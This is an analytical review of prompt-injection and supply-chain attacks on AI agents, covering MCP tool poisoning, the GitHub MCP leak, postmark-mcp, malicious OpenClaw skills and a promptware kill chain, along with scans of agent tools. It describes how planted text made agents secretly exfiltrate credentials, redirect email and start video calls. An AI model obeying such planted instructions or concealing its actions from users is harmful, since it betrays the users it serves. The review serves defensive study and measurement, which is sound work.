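Only the MCP row uses exact dates, taken from announcements, disclosures and package records. The other rows are approximate, counted in calendar months, and need checking against the original announcements before being used in calculations. "Unknown" means that no first case has been established, though there may have been one.

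### MCP: instructions in the tool descriptions

Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presented MCP as a common standard to replace custom connections for each new data source. When an agent connects to an MCP server, the server sends a description of each tool it offers. The model reads these descriptions to learn what the tools do and what input they need, so whoever writes a description can add text to the model's context.

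Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) demonstrated an attack through this route 127 days after the launch. The researchers hid instructions in the description of a tool they had written to add two numbers. The instructions told the model to read two credential files on the user's computer and pass their contents to the tool as a "sidenote", without mentioning this to the user. The coding agent Cursor did so. It first asked the user to approve the tool call, but the approval window did not show the full input, so the user could not see the private key in it.

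In a second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one that could send email and another that offered the tool for adding numbers. This time they wrote in the tool's description that all email had to go to a particular address for technical reasons. Cursor then sent the user's email to that address, even when the user had named a different recipient. Cursor never had to call the malicious tool, because reading its description was enough. A log of tool calls would therefore have shown only the trusted server's tool.

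Invariant Labs also warned that a server can change a tool's description after the user has approved the tool. The company recommended that agents store a checksum, a short code calculated from the description, and refuse the tool if the code changes. Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, did not report how often its attacks succeeded, so its experiments show only that the attacks were possible.

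The next demonstration, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), was published 6.0 months after MCP's launch and used GitHub's own server rather than a malicious tool. Willison later chose that server as his example of the lethal trifecta. The researchers put instructions in an issue, a kind of public bug report, and posted it in a public code repository. When the repository's owner asked an agent to look at the open issues, the agent read the instructions, fetched information from the owner's private repositories and published it in the public one. The information included the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America. The researchers had set up the owner and the repositories for the test.

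The agent ran on Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model. By default, the application asked the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs noted that many users allow every call and stop watching. The company also said that GitHub's server had no faulty code, so GitHub could not fix the problem by changing the server alone.

### MCP: two flaws that got numbers

Two days after the GitHub demonstration, a different MCP flaw received a CVE. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-5277* (2025), a crafted prompt could make the program aws-mcp-server run an attacker's commands on the user's computer. Both attacks can start with text that the model reads, but only aws-mcp-server had a coding error to correct. The time until the first CVE therefore depends on when someone finds faulty code, not on when users first become vulnerable.

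An earlier MCP CVE may exist. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) collected 24 validated vulnerabilities, but most of the records lacked an exact publication date. These 24 are a small part of the total, since Girnus and colleagues counted 95 MCP CVEs for 2025 alone.

The best-known of these flaws, CVE-2025-6514, followed on 9 July, 7.4 months after the launch. It was in mcp-remote, a program that passes messages between an AI application and an MCP server elsewhere on the internet. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) explains that many applications needed mcp-remote because they could at first connect only to servers on the same computer.

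When a remote server requires a login, it sends mcp-remote the address of a login page, which mcp-remote opens in the user's browser. Versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 opened whatever address the server sent. On Windows, the address passed through a command interpreter, so a malicious server could include a command in the address and the computer would run it. On macOS and Linux, JFrog could start programs but had less control over what they did. An attacker on the user's local network could also exploit the flaw by intercepting an unencrypted connection to a legitimate server. Version 0.1.16 fixed the flaw.

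The attack doesn't depend on any decision by a language model, because the damage happens while the two programs are still setting up the connection. It exploits an ordinary software flaw in a new product. JFrog gave the flaw a CVSS severity score of 9.6, even though the victim has to connect to the server first. A score can be that high in such cases if the damage spreads beyond the flawed component.

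JFrog called CVE-2025-6514 the first case of full remote code execution achieved through MCP "in a real-world scenario". The phrase refers to a test on real software, not an attack on a real victim. MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025) marked exploitation as "none" on the day of publication, though that doesn't rule out later attacks. The vulnerability therefore belongs in the CVE column, not among malicious uses.

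It also shows how much the measured delay depends on the choice of launch date. Remote servers became common only some time after MCP's launch, so 7.4 months overstates how long this route had been open. JFrog reported that Cursor and other applications had recently started to connect to remote servers directly, so the need for mcp-remote was already shrinking, although Help Net Security calls it "core MCP infrastructure".

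### postmark-mcp: the first malicious server found

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email. It had an official MCP server on GitHub, but says it had never published one on npm, where JavaScript programmers get packages. In September 2025 someone else published a package called postmark-mcp there. According to the security company Koi, which discovered the attack, the package was a copy of the official code. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that blind-copied every email to the attacker.

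An agent using the package would have had no sign of the attack. When the user asked it to send a message, it called the mail tool, which sent the message and reported success. The attacker didn't have to inject a prompt or get past a refusal, because the harmful step took place inside the tool, after the model had called it.

The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September, 9.7 months after MCP's launch. Koi published its findings on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, so public discovery came 10.0 months after the launch.

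If the package appeared on 15 September, the attacker published all fifteen clean versions within about two days, and few people could have come to rely on it before the attack. That casts doubt on the accounts from Koi and Postmark, which both describe the clean versions as building up trust. The package also would not fit Koi's warning about tools that are legitimate "for months" before they turn malicious. The clean versions may still have made the package look mature, since a version number like 1.0.15 suggests a history of fixes.

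The number of victims is just as uncertain. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20% were in active use, treated these as 300 organisations and assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day:

1,500 × 0.2 × 10 = 3,000 and 1,500 × 0.2 × 50 = 15,000 stolen emails a day.

The Hacker News reports 1,643 total downloads, but as with LiteLLM, this is not a count of victims. Neither Koi nor Postmark names a victim. If only 2% of the weekly downloads led to an organisation using the package, the estimate would fall to between 300 and 1,500 emails a day. Koi sells software that blocks such packages.

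The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but this did not remove it from computers where it was already installed. Users who had pinned version 1.0.15 would have been safe. A checksum of the tool's description would not have helped, because the attacker changed the code and could leave the description unchanged.

Invariant Labs had published its first MCP attacks 5.6 months earlier, and one of them also sent a user's email to a stranger. But postmark-mcp used no hidden instructions. It impersonated a known package, which is an old trick on npm, and the attacker could have done the same to an ordinary mail library before MCP existed. The gap is therefore not good evidence that criminals took about half a year to copy the researchers.

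A count of CVEs would miss the attack, because a CVE identifies a flaw in a product and this package worked as its author intended. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) lists no CVE for it. It instead has a number in a separate series for malicious packages, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025).

### Chatbots, office assistants and browsers

Brodt and colleagues date indirect prompt injection to 2023, the year widely used chatbots began to read the web. Microsoft opened Bing Chat to its first users in February. By March, researchers had shown that hidden text on a web page could make the chatbot try to trick the user into revealing personal details.

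OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023. They let the chatbot read web pages, search for flights or handle email through services run by other companies. In May, Johann Rehberger, who also wrote the August 2025 series of reports, showed that text read through one plugin could make ChatGPT use another. This was about two months after the announcement, but only days after most subscribers got access in the middle of May.

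The two office assistants launched within two months of each other, but attacks on them were published after very different delays. Google connected its chatbot Bard to users' email and files in September 2023, and in November Rehberger published an attack that used a shared document to steal a user's conversation. Microsoft 365 Copilot went on general sale to companies that November, but he did not publish his attack on it until August 2024. He had reported the flaw to Microsoft in January, so it was known but not public for most of those nine months. Copilot was also available only to large customers at first, which made it harder for independent researchers to test.

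The 19 months Copilot took to receive a CVE, for EchoLeak, are an even weaker measure of how long it took to find a flaw. Microsoft changed its CVE numbering policy in 2024, and an equally serious flaw found before then might never have received a CVE.

AI browsers let an agent read web pages and click on things for the user. Perplexity launched one, Comet, in July 2025. In August Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed that an attacker could take control of Comet through a comment on a public forum when the user asked for a summary of the page. In the demonstration, the agent opened the user's email, found a one-time login code and posted it where the attacker could read it. Researchers published prompt injections against OpenAI's browser Atlas within days of its launch in October.

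### Malicious skills for OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that runs on the user's own computer, first appeared under another name in November 2025. Its users can add skills from a public site called ClawHub, where almost anyone could publish at the time. Anthropic had introduced the skill format for its own agents in October 2025, and within two weeks researchers had shown that a line hidden in a skill's files could make an agent leak data.

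VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, reported in February 2026 that hundreds of OpenClaw skills showed signs of being malicious. Many came from a single account that had published more than 300 skills. The skills were presented as tools for ordinary jobs, such as tracking share prices or summarising videos, but according to their instructions, they worked only if the user first installed another program. On a Mac, that program stole passwords and other private data.

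The skill itself often contained no malicious code. A conventional virus scanner looks for harmful programs, but it would find a text file with setup instructions much like those for legitimate software. The harm came when a person, or an agent using a command line on their behalf, followed the instructions.

Malicious use began at most four months after the format launched and about three months after OpenClaw's first release. The number of malicious skills is a poor guide to the number of attackers, because one person can upload hundreds of near-identical files.

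In the postmark-mcp and OpenClaw skills incidents, attackers used an impersonated package and a fake installation step, methods that criminals had long used on other software. They needed only a place to publish and people willing to install what they found there. A short delay before malicious use may therefore reflect a new interface's open marketplace rather than criminals getting faster at attacking language models.

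### Are the delays getting shorter?

The delays to a first demonstration show no clear trend. In order of launch, they are 1, 2, 2, 9, 4, 0, 1 and 0 months. The interfaces launched since April 2025 all have short delays, but so do those from early 2023. The delays for Bard and Copilot, which offered similar access and launched in the same autumn, differ by nearly as much as any two in the table.

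Only two delays to malicious use are known, 9.7 months for MCP and at most 4 months for skills. Two cases can't establish that delays are getting shorter, and at least four other things could explain why the delay was so much shorter for skills.

We can measure the delay between an interface's launch and its first malicious use only if someone has attacked it and someone else has noticed. This selection effect favours short delays among recent interfaces. Suppose attacks come 3, 9 or 24 months after launch, each equally often. By September 2026, all the attacks on interfaces launched in early 2023 would have happened, and the average delay would be 12 months. For interfaces launched in September 2025, only the attacks that took 3 or 9 months would have happened, so the average would be 6 months even though attackers were no faster.

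Catalogues can't correct for incidents that go unreported. Kumar and colleagues compare their registry to NASA's collection of voluntary aviation safety reports. NASA warns that these reports can't show the total number of events or a stable trend, because nobody knows what went unreported.

**Interfaces still waiting for an attack.** Leaving these out makes attacks look faster than they are. Statisticians who study survival times deal with the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. The Kaplan–Meier method uses each patient for as long as they were observed. Applied to interfaces, the estimated share that remain unattacked after time t is

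S(t) = the product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all attack times up to t,

where dᵢ is the number of interfaces first attacked at time i and nᵢ is the number still unattacked and under observation just before it.

Take five invented interfaces. Attackers hit two of them, after 4 and 10 months, and the other three are still unattacked after 6, 17 and 30 months. The average delay for the two attacked interfaces is 7 months. At 4 months, one of five is attacked, so S = 4/5. By 10 months one interface has dropped out of observation and three are left, of which one is attacked, so

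S(10) = 4/5 × 2/3 ≈ 0.53.

More than half of the interfaces would be expected to last beyond 10 months, which the average of 7 hides.

The Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents built by different companies exchange messages and tasks, may be a real example. Google announced it in April 2025, and researchers described how to abuse it within weeks. If no criminal had used it by the end of September 2026, its delay would be more than 17 months and still growing, longer than either delay in the table. But messages between agents mostly pass through companies' private systems, so an attack could have happened without becoming public. ChatGPT plugins raise a different problem because they can no longer be attacked. OpenAI shut them down in April 2024, about a year after announcing them.

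Criminals gain little from attacking an interface that almost nobody uses, so they may wait until it is popular. The delay between release and first attack would then partly measure how quickly the interface gained users. Suppose one interface takes nine months to reach 100,000 users, another takes three, and attackers strike each a month later. The delays would be ten months and four months, close to those for MCP and skills, even though the attackers reacted equally fast.

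How quickly each interface gained users may have affected how soon it was attacked. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* shows a rapid rise in MCP projects on GitHub from early 2025 to early 2026, so MCP had far fewer users in its first months than when postmark-mcp appeared. OpenClaw became popular within days in late January 2026, and malicious skills appeared at almost the same time. Counting from when each interface reached a fixed number of users would allow a fairer comparison, but companies seldom publish those figures.

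Having more researchers can shorten the delay before an attack is found, even if the new interface is no easier to attack than the old one. If N researchers work independently and each is equally likely to find an attack on any given day, the average wait for the first attack is proportional to 1/N, so twice as many researchers would halve the delay.

More people, or more automated tools, seem to be looking for flaws. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) counted GitHub-reviewed security advisories, which cover open-source software of all kinds. There were between 3,376 and 3,693 a year from 2023 to 2025, and 10,492 from January to 23 September 2026. The daily rate rose from at most about 10 to 39. OpenClaw accounts for 629 of the 2026 advisories, or 6%, so it can't explain the increase. At that pace, any new product is likely to receive its first CVE sooner than it would have in 2023.

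Extra scrutiny affects the three delays differently. It directly shortens the delays to a demonstration and to a CVE, because researchers produce both. It makes criminal attacks easier to find, but it can't make them happen sooner unless criminals learn from what researchers publish. Koi's software flagged postmark-mcp after a one-line change, and Koi published its report eight days after the malicious version came out. In 2023 few companies were watching AI tools this way, so a similar attack on an early chatbot plugin might have gone unnoticed. The table would then show "unknown", as it would if there had been no attack.

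## Do attacks on agents now have more stages?

The delay before a first attack shows when someone breaks into a new interface, but not how far they get. One attack might only make an agent give a wrong answer, while another stays in the agent's memory and spreads to other programs. To measure this difference, Brodt and colleagues counted the stages each attack covers in a paper posted in January 2026 and expanded in February. In their sample, attacks with four or more stages rose from none in 2023 to 15 in 2025 and early 2026.

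### The seven stages

A kill chain describes an attack as a series of steps, so that defenders can look for places to stop it. Lockheed Martin published a well-known kill chain for computer intrusions in 2011. Brodt and colleagues adapted the idea to what they call promptware, which is text, images or audio that make a language model behave like malware. They exclude attacks that exploit only ordinary software, so the mcp-remote flaw and the postmark-mcp package would not qualify.

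| Stage | What the attacker achieves | What the agent needs to have |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Planted text reaches the model | A way to read outside content |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something it would otherwise refuse (a jailbreak) | Nothing more |
| Reconnaissance | The model finds out what data and tools it can reach | Tools that list or search |
| Persistence | The planted text remains for later use | A memory, mailbox or other store |
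| Command and control | The agent keeps fetching new orders | Access to the internet |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other programs or people | Permissions in other programs, or a way to send messages |
| Action on the objective | The attacker gets the intended result | A tool that can produce it |

In an ordinary intrusion, the attacker starts with reconnaissance from outside, whereas a promptware attacker gets in first and then uses the model to explore the target. Attackers can also skip or combine stages. An attack that gets in and achieves something already covers two stages, and every case in the sample covers at least two.

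### A calendar invitation with five stages

In August 2025, Nassi (one of the paper's four authors) and two other researchers published an attack on Google Assistant. They put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation and sent it to a test victim. The attack gained initial access when the victim asked about upcoming meetings, because the assistant could read the calendar and so passed the instructions to the model.

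The attacker used the title to tell the assistant that opening links was now part of its job. Brodt and colleagues count this as privilege escalation because it led the assistant to go beyond its task. The attacker also used the title to tell the assistant to wait until the user said something like "thank you". This delay can defeat a defence that stops an agent from changing its plans while it reads untrusted text, because the harmful step comes later, in reply to the user.

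The attack also had persistence, because the invitation stayed in the calendar, where the assistant could read it again the next time the user asked about meetings. Lateral movement depended on the assistant's permission to open other apps on the phone, and the assistant used that permission to start Zoom. The action on the objective was to stream video of the user. Without permission to open links or apps, the assistant could not have started the call, even after reading the invitation.

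This attack involved no reconnaissance or command and control. Only two of the 36 cases achieved command and control through prompts alone. In one, which Rehberger published in October 2024, a web page made ChatGPT save an instruction in its long-term memory. The instruction was to visit a public GitHub page in each new conversation and follow whatever orders Rehberger had posted there. The other was Reprompt, a January 2026 attack on Microsoft Copilot.

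In several other cases, researchers used a prompt injection to install ordinary malware, which then communicated with the attacker. Brodt and colleagues do not count this as command and control because the language model is not involved in the communication. An attack that gives control of the victim's whole computer can therefore have a lower stage count than one that gives control of only a chatbot.

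### Most of the rise came before 2025

Brodt and colleagues chose 36 prominent studies and incidents and recorded which stages each one covered. The averages in the table are based on their counts.

| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three | Four | Five | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 2025 to early 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 4.0 |

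None of the three cases in 2023 involved persistence or lateral movement. In 2024, 6 of 12 cases (50%) involved persistence and 3 (25%) involved lateral movement. Of the 21 later cases, 12 (57%) involved persistence and 8 (38%) involved lateral movement. No attack covered more than five stages.

The average number of stages per attack rose by about 1.1 between 2023 and 2024, but by only 0.2 after that. The 2023 average comes from only three cases, so one more long attack that year would have made the early rise considerably smaller. The share of cases with four or more stages rose from 58% in 2024 to 71% in the latest period, but if all 33 cases from these two periods came at random from a single pool, a rise at least this large would still occur about 35% of the time.

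The paper's totals are inconsistent. The number of attacks with four or more stages is at least 21 in the abstract, at least 15 in the introduction and 22 in the table. The 15 is the subtotal for 2025 and early 2026, which the authors probably copied into the introduction by mistake. For 2024, one passage gives five cases with persistence and two with five stages, while the table and the analysis give six and three. Counting one fewer attack with four or more stages in 2024 would produce the abstract's 21. These discrepancies remain in the February version, and Schneier's page for the paper repeats the abstract's figure. They barely affect the trend, but they suggest that the coding was still changing while the authors were writing.

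### Longer chains or different products?

Part of the rise probably comes from features added to the products. A chatbot without a memory or a mailbox has few places to store an attacker's instructions, and an attack can't spread easily from a chatbot that can't open other programs. As companies added these features, researchers could demonstrate more stages without becoming more skilful. To that extent, the count measures a growing attack surface, but only for the products researchers chose to attack.

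The definition of persistence also makes it easy for an attack to gain a stage. Brodt and colleagues distinguish persistence that depends on retrieval, as with the calendar invitation, from persistence in a memory that the model reads in every conversation, but either kind adds one stage. Moving the same instructions from a chat message to an email can therefore add a stage just because the email stays in the inbox. A poisoned web page may also still be there on the next visit, so anyone counting stages has to decide where persistence begins.

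The paper's January and February versions show how much such coding decisions matter. The January version had only five stages, without reconnaissance or command and control, and described several attacks as covering the complete chain. The February version has seven stages, and no attack covers them all. Rehberger's attack on Claude Computer Use, an agent that operates a computer, covered five stages in January but only four in February, even though the later version has more stages.

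*ChainWatch* (2026) divides the chain differently from Brodt and colleagues. It has six stages for attacks through MCP, starting with reconnaissance and a period of harmless behaviour to build trust, and no separate stages for persistence or command and control. The attack on ChatGPT's memory covers five of Brodt and colleagues' stages but would cover at most three of *ChainWatch*'s: injection, escalation and exfiltration (sending data out). Stage counts from the two schemes therefore can't go into one time series.

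### Prominent cases and real attacks

A review that covers only prominent attacks could show a trend towards longer chains even if the typical attack hasn't changed. Suppose one in ten published attacks has a long chain every year. If researchers published 10 attacks in 2023 and 300 in 2025, 1 attack from 2023 and 30 from 2025 would have long chains. A review of the 3 most striking attacks from 2023 and the 21 most striking from 2025 might then find long chains in a third of the first sample and all of the second.

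Researchers also had reasons to build longer chains. By 2025, showing that an assistant could leak an email was unlikely to attract much attention, but an attack that turned on a camera or spread between computers was new. At least five of the 36 cases are by Rehberger, who presented some of them at hacking conferences. Nassi helped create the calendar attack and has written about promptware since 2024, so the sample includes work by someone with a stake in the theory.

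The kill chain may now influence the attacks that researchers design. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), a benchmark, labels parts of its test attacks with Brodt and colleagues' stages. One test spreads four attack messages over 24 sessions, with initial access in the fourth session, persistence in the ninth and lateral movement in the fourteenth. This is a sensible way to test whether a defence can detect a slow attack. But if future reviews include attacks built to follow the chain, the average number of stages will rise even if real attacks haven't changed.

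Many of the 36 cases are demonstrations with no real victim, including the calendar attack and the one on ChatGPT's memory. Some retellings blur this distinction, such as the website Failure First, which describes the 21 as "documented real-world attacks". The abstract describes them as "documented attacks" drawn from both studies and real-world incidents. The systems were real products, but that doesn't mean criminals attacked them. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the academic literature on agent security is extensive, but relatively few operational incidents have been documented.

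The real incidents that Brodt and colleagues describe don't suggest that criminals need attacks with many stages. In late 2023, someone got a car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a vehicle for one dollar by telling it to agree with anything, although nobody lost money. In early 2025, a thief took about $105,000 in cryptocurrency from AiXBT, a trading agent, by getting into its dashboard and queuing commands there. The theft didn't require a planted web page, a poisoned memory or a worm.

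An attack with more stages isn't necessarily more dangerous. An injected email that makes an agent send money could do serious harm in two stages. A longer attack also gives the defender more chances to stop it. If each stage works 80% of the time, independently of the others, an attack that needs two stages has a 0.8² = 64% chance of success, and one that needs five has a 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% chance. In practice, some stages make an attack more likely to succeed, as when persistence allows a second attempt.

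Published chains also leave out most failures. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) collected entries from two prompt-injection contests, and only about 2% of the distinct entries achieved their objective. The average number of stages in Brodt and colleagues' sample could rise even if a smaller share of attempts got past the first stage, as long as the few successes became more elaborate.

Stage counts are more useful for deciding where to add defences. Brodt and colleagues reviewed the available protections and found three against lateral movement, three against command and control, and none against reconnaissance. Most effort had gone into blocking injections and jailbreaks, though Brodt and colleagues expect some attackers to get through those stages anyway.

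### Coding the parts of an injection

Cases can also be coded with the model in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026), which records how an attack is put together instead of how far it gets. McHugh works for Preamble, a company that reported prompt injection to OpenAI in 2022. His model has seven components, which EchoLeak can illustrate.

| Component | Meaning | In EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
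| Carrier | The ordinary-looking content that holds the instructions | An email |
| Delivery vector | Whether the attacker is the user or plants the text elsewhere | Planted, and then retrieved by Copilot |
| Concealment | What hides the instructions from people or filters | Not listed separately |
| Context-break | Text that makes the earlier task seem finished | Separators in the text |
| Privilege escalation | How the attack gets past a refusal or misuses existing permissions | Misuse of Copilot's existing access |
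| Payload | What the attacker wants done | Extract secrets |
| Return channel | How the results reach the attacker | An image link relayed through Microsoft Teams |

Many attacks lack some of these components. McHugh also records persistence in a separate field, so an email that remains in a mailbox doesn't automatically make an attack look more advanced.

The privilege escalation component separates jailbreaks from what McHugh calls capability abuse, which makes an agent misuse access it already has. EchoLeak is mainly capability abuse. Coders can confuse the two when counting stages. If they count both as privilege escalation, almost any harmful attack on an agent gets that stage, whereas many attacks have one fewer stage if only jailbreaks count.

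McHugh labels the attacker's intention and ignores the wording. Requests to "show current customer info" and "pull the active account record" get the same label if both target the same tool. A researcher who publishes fifty rewordings of one attack would therefore add fifty prompts but no new technique. Counting new combinations of components each year could help separate new methods from reworded old ones, although the total would depend on how finely the person labelling the attacks divided each component.

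The model can also describe real attempts that failed. In June 2025, the security company Check Point examined a malware sample that included an instruction for any AI system analysing it to report that it had found no malware. None of the AI models Check Point tested followed the instruction. McHugh records the intended effect and leaves the return channel empty, because the attacker didn't need data back. A stage count would give this attempt a low score, even though it was a real attempt and some of the five-stage attacks were not.

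The component model can't yet show growth, because McHugh applies it to a few examples and gives no yearly counts. He also expects analysts to disagree about where one goal ends and the next begins, but hasn't measured how often they do. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a larger review, splits published work into 284 separate attacks and records persistence and supporting evidence in separate fields. Researchers could use fields like these to count the stages of demonstrations and real attacks separately, which Brodt and colleagues' yearly totals don't allow.

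## What do scans of agent tools and web pages find?

Unlike catalogues, vulnerability databases and stage counts, scans don't depend on somebody reporting an attack or a flaw. Researchers run the same test on every item in a collection of tools or web pages and count the matches, so they know how many items they examined as well as how many matched. One kind of scan inspects what agents can load, such as MCP servers and skills, and the other searches the web for hostile text that agents might read.

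A match can indicate a capability, a flaw or hostile text, depending on what the scan tests for. For a mail tool, these could be the ability to send mail, a bug that makes the tool run code when it receives a crafted message, or an instruction in its description to copy every message to a stranger. An attack succeeds only if an agent also loads the tool or reads the page and then does what the attacker wanted.

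### Three scans of agent tools

Reco's *The State of Agent Security 2026* (2026), the source of the two monthly CVE averages, also covers 500 MCP servers from npm. Half of them can run shell commands on the host computer. Infosecurity Magazine reports that more than 80% can read or write local files and about 75% can connect to outside servers. Just over a quarter accept connections over a network, and half of those, or roughly one in eight of the 500, have no authentication.

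Apart from the missing authentication, these are capabilities that a server may need. One that runs a programmer's tests, for example, has to be able to run commands. Reco is more concerned about combinations. It reports that 62% of the servers can both read local data and reach the internet, and that two in five can also run commands. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 62% have all three capabilities, which can't be right if only half of the servers can run commands.

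The 62% of servers with both file access and network access is close to what chance would produce, since about 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% would have both if the two were unrelated. The figure for all three powers may be too low, because a server that can run any shell command can usually use one to read files or reach the internet.

*The Supply Chain Under Every AI Agent*, from the security vendor Straiker, covers a much larger collection of 17,651 MCP servers. Straiker analyses their code, tests their behaviour and inspects their descriptions. It reports at least one vulnerability in 4,242 servers (24%). It rates 1,911 of these servers as critical or high, which is 45% of the vulnerable servers but 11% of the whole collection.

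Straiker also catalogued 130,667 tools and classed 28.6% of them as dangerous. This again measures what tools can do, although a banner on the page gives the 28.6% as a share of MCP servers. The largest group of dangerous tools gives access to databases, which is why people install them. Only 6,470 tools (5%) run code or shell commands. Even if each belonged to a different server, at most 37% of Straiker's servers could run commands, compared with half of Reco's.

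Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* reports a different figure, from Noma Security. The scans probably covered different collections and may have used different definitions. Straiker seems to put each dangerous tool in a single category, so a file tool that can also run commands might not count as one that runs commands.

In the third scan, Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and skills between July and October 2026 to find malicious ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Ox found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers and 26% of the skills it flagged as suspicious. Tool poisoning means planting instructions in a tool's description, as Invariant Labs did. Ox also found code that runs during installation or loading in 16% of the flagged servers and none of the flagged skills.

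These are shares of flagged items, and Infosecurity Magazine doesn't give the number flagged, so we can't work out how common poisoned tools are. If Ox had flagged 100 out of 10,000 MCP servers, 22% would mean 22 poisoned servers, or 0.22% of the total. If it had flagged 2,000, there would be 440, or 4.4%.

Ox also reports that 82% were malicious in the first version it observed, which must also refer to flagged servers. The first version Ox observed may not be the first one published, so this figure does not establish that most attackers skip clean early versions like those of postmark-mcp. If Ox began watching in July, a server that turned malicious in May would appear to have been malicious from the start.

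| Scan | Items behind the percentage | What a match shows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reco | 500 MCP servers from npm | Capability | 50% can run shell commands |
| Straiker | 17,651 MCP servers | Flaw | 24% have at least one |
| Ox | Flagged MCP servers, number not given | Hostile text | 22% contain it |

The 50%, 24% and 22% results measure different things, so they don't show whether MCP servers were getting safer. All three could be true of the same 10,000 servers on the same day if 5,000 could run commands, 2,400 had a flaw, and 22 of 100 flagged servers contained hostile instructions. Measuring a trend would require the same test on comparable collections at different dates, but each of these vendors has published only one result for its own collection.

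The scans also give every published tool the same weight, however many people use it. This matters a great deal for MCP, where researchers at Trend Micro's TrendAI saw so many new servers that they wondered whether there were more servers than users.

### How many flagged flaws are real?

In *Hunt Them All*, the same researchers, Oliveira and Fiser, used AI agents to search the code of about 19,000 MCP server repositories, then checked a sample of the results to measure how often the scan raised false alarms.

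1. An agent based on Google's Gemini flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities.
2. A second agent, using the same model, removed the obvious mistakes and kept just over 15,000.
3. The researchers drew 2,287 of these at random and gave them to an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept 438.
4. They reviewed the 438 by hand and confirmed 93 as exploitable.

Only 4.1% of the sampled vulnerabilities passed manual review. Most of the 345 that failed were cases where the agent had ignored the context. In some, it had reported a way to write to a database even though the server already allowed its users to do that.

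Oliveira and Fiser had also told the agent not to count missing authentication, because most MCP servers have none. The agent counted it anyway in 17% of cases. Reco treats missing authentication as a warning sign, and a scan that counted it as a vulnerability would classify a far higher share of the same servers as vulnerable.

From the 4.1%, Oliveira and Fiser estimate that about 770 of the 19,000 repositories are exploitable. This mixes two units, because the 4.1% is a share of flagged vulnerabilities and they apply it to repositories. Applied to the vulnerabilities that were left after the second step, it gives

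0.041 × 15,000 ≈ 610 exploitable flaws.

The 93 confirmed flaws came from 68 repositories. At the same ratio, 610 flaws would affect about 450 repositories, or 2% of the total. The true number of flaws could be higher, because nobody reviewed the 1,849 vulnerabilities that the third agent discarded. Oliveira and Fiser say it may have missed 40% of the real ones, which would raise the estimate to about 1,000 flaws.

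That is still far fewer than the 4,242 vulnerable servers Straiker found in a collection of similar size. Some of the gap could come from the choice of servers or from weaknesses that Straiker counts but Oliveira and Fiser don't. But Straiker publishes no false-alarm rate for its 24%, so the share of its servers that an attacker could exploit is unknown.

### Four figures for malicious skills

Skills are harder to scan for hostile text because even a harmless skill consists of instructions. A skill for posting reports to a company's chat system, for example, has to tell the agent to send data out. Ox found such instructions in 44% of skills, presumably again counting only flagged ones, compared with 26% for prompt injection and tool poisoning.

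Estimates of unsafe skills on ClawHub, the public site for OpenClaw skills, depend on what researchers count. Straiker classes about 5% of the skills it analysed there as either overtly malicious or in a dangerous grey area, while Reco puts the malicious share at 12%. Snyk scanned a collection of about 4,000 skills (a size inferred from its percentages) and found a critical problem in 534 (13.4%) and a flaw of some kind in 1,467 (36.8%). *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* <!-- -->(2026) applies the strictest standard, reporting 76 skills that were confirmed by hand as malicious after an automated scan of a ClawHub archive.

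Snyk's broadest category includes careless programming, such as writing a secret key into the code. Straiker cites Snyk for finding prompt-injection payloads in "roughly a third" of packages, which appears to be the 36.8% in that category. If so, Straiker has reported a count of flawed packages as a count of packages containing hostile text.

### A hundred agents with the lethal trifecta

In *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026) scored 100 whole agent products with a method called AIRQ and found Willison's lethal trifecta in 98 of them. They conclude that one hostile document "can compromise almost any agent in production". The security company Adversa AI, which hosts the project, makes the stronger claim that 98% of the agents "ship critically vulnerable out of the box".

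Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* describes how the 100 agents were assessed. A series of AI programs collects public documents about each product and scores it in its default settings, and people then review any results the programs flag. Nobody attacked the agents to test them. The test for the trifecta ignores defences, so an email agent that blocked every planted instruction would still count among the 98.

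The choice of products also makes a high figure likely. Neelou and colleagues excluded products that only chat, and required an agent to have at least two of four features: autonomous action, tool use, lasting memory and the ability to break a task into steps. They acknowledge that confirmed attacks in the wild are mostly supply-chain compromises and ordinary software failures, while the dramatic prompt-injection attacks come largely from laboratories.

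AIRQ also gives each agent a numerical attack surface score, A, from 1 to 10. The programs rate ten factors, such as memory and tool execution, from 0 to 4. They then add up to 2 points to a factor if someone has published evidence of an attack on that agent, with a maximum of 5 per factor. The score is

A = 2 × the sum of wᵢ × min(5, baseᵢ + evidenceᵢ),

where the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Any agent with the trifecta gets at least 4.8.

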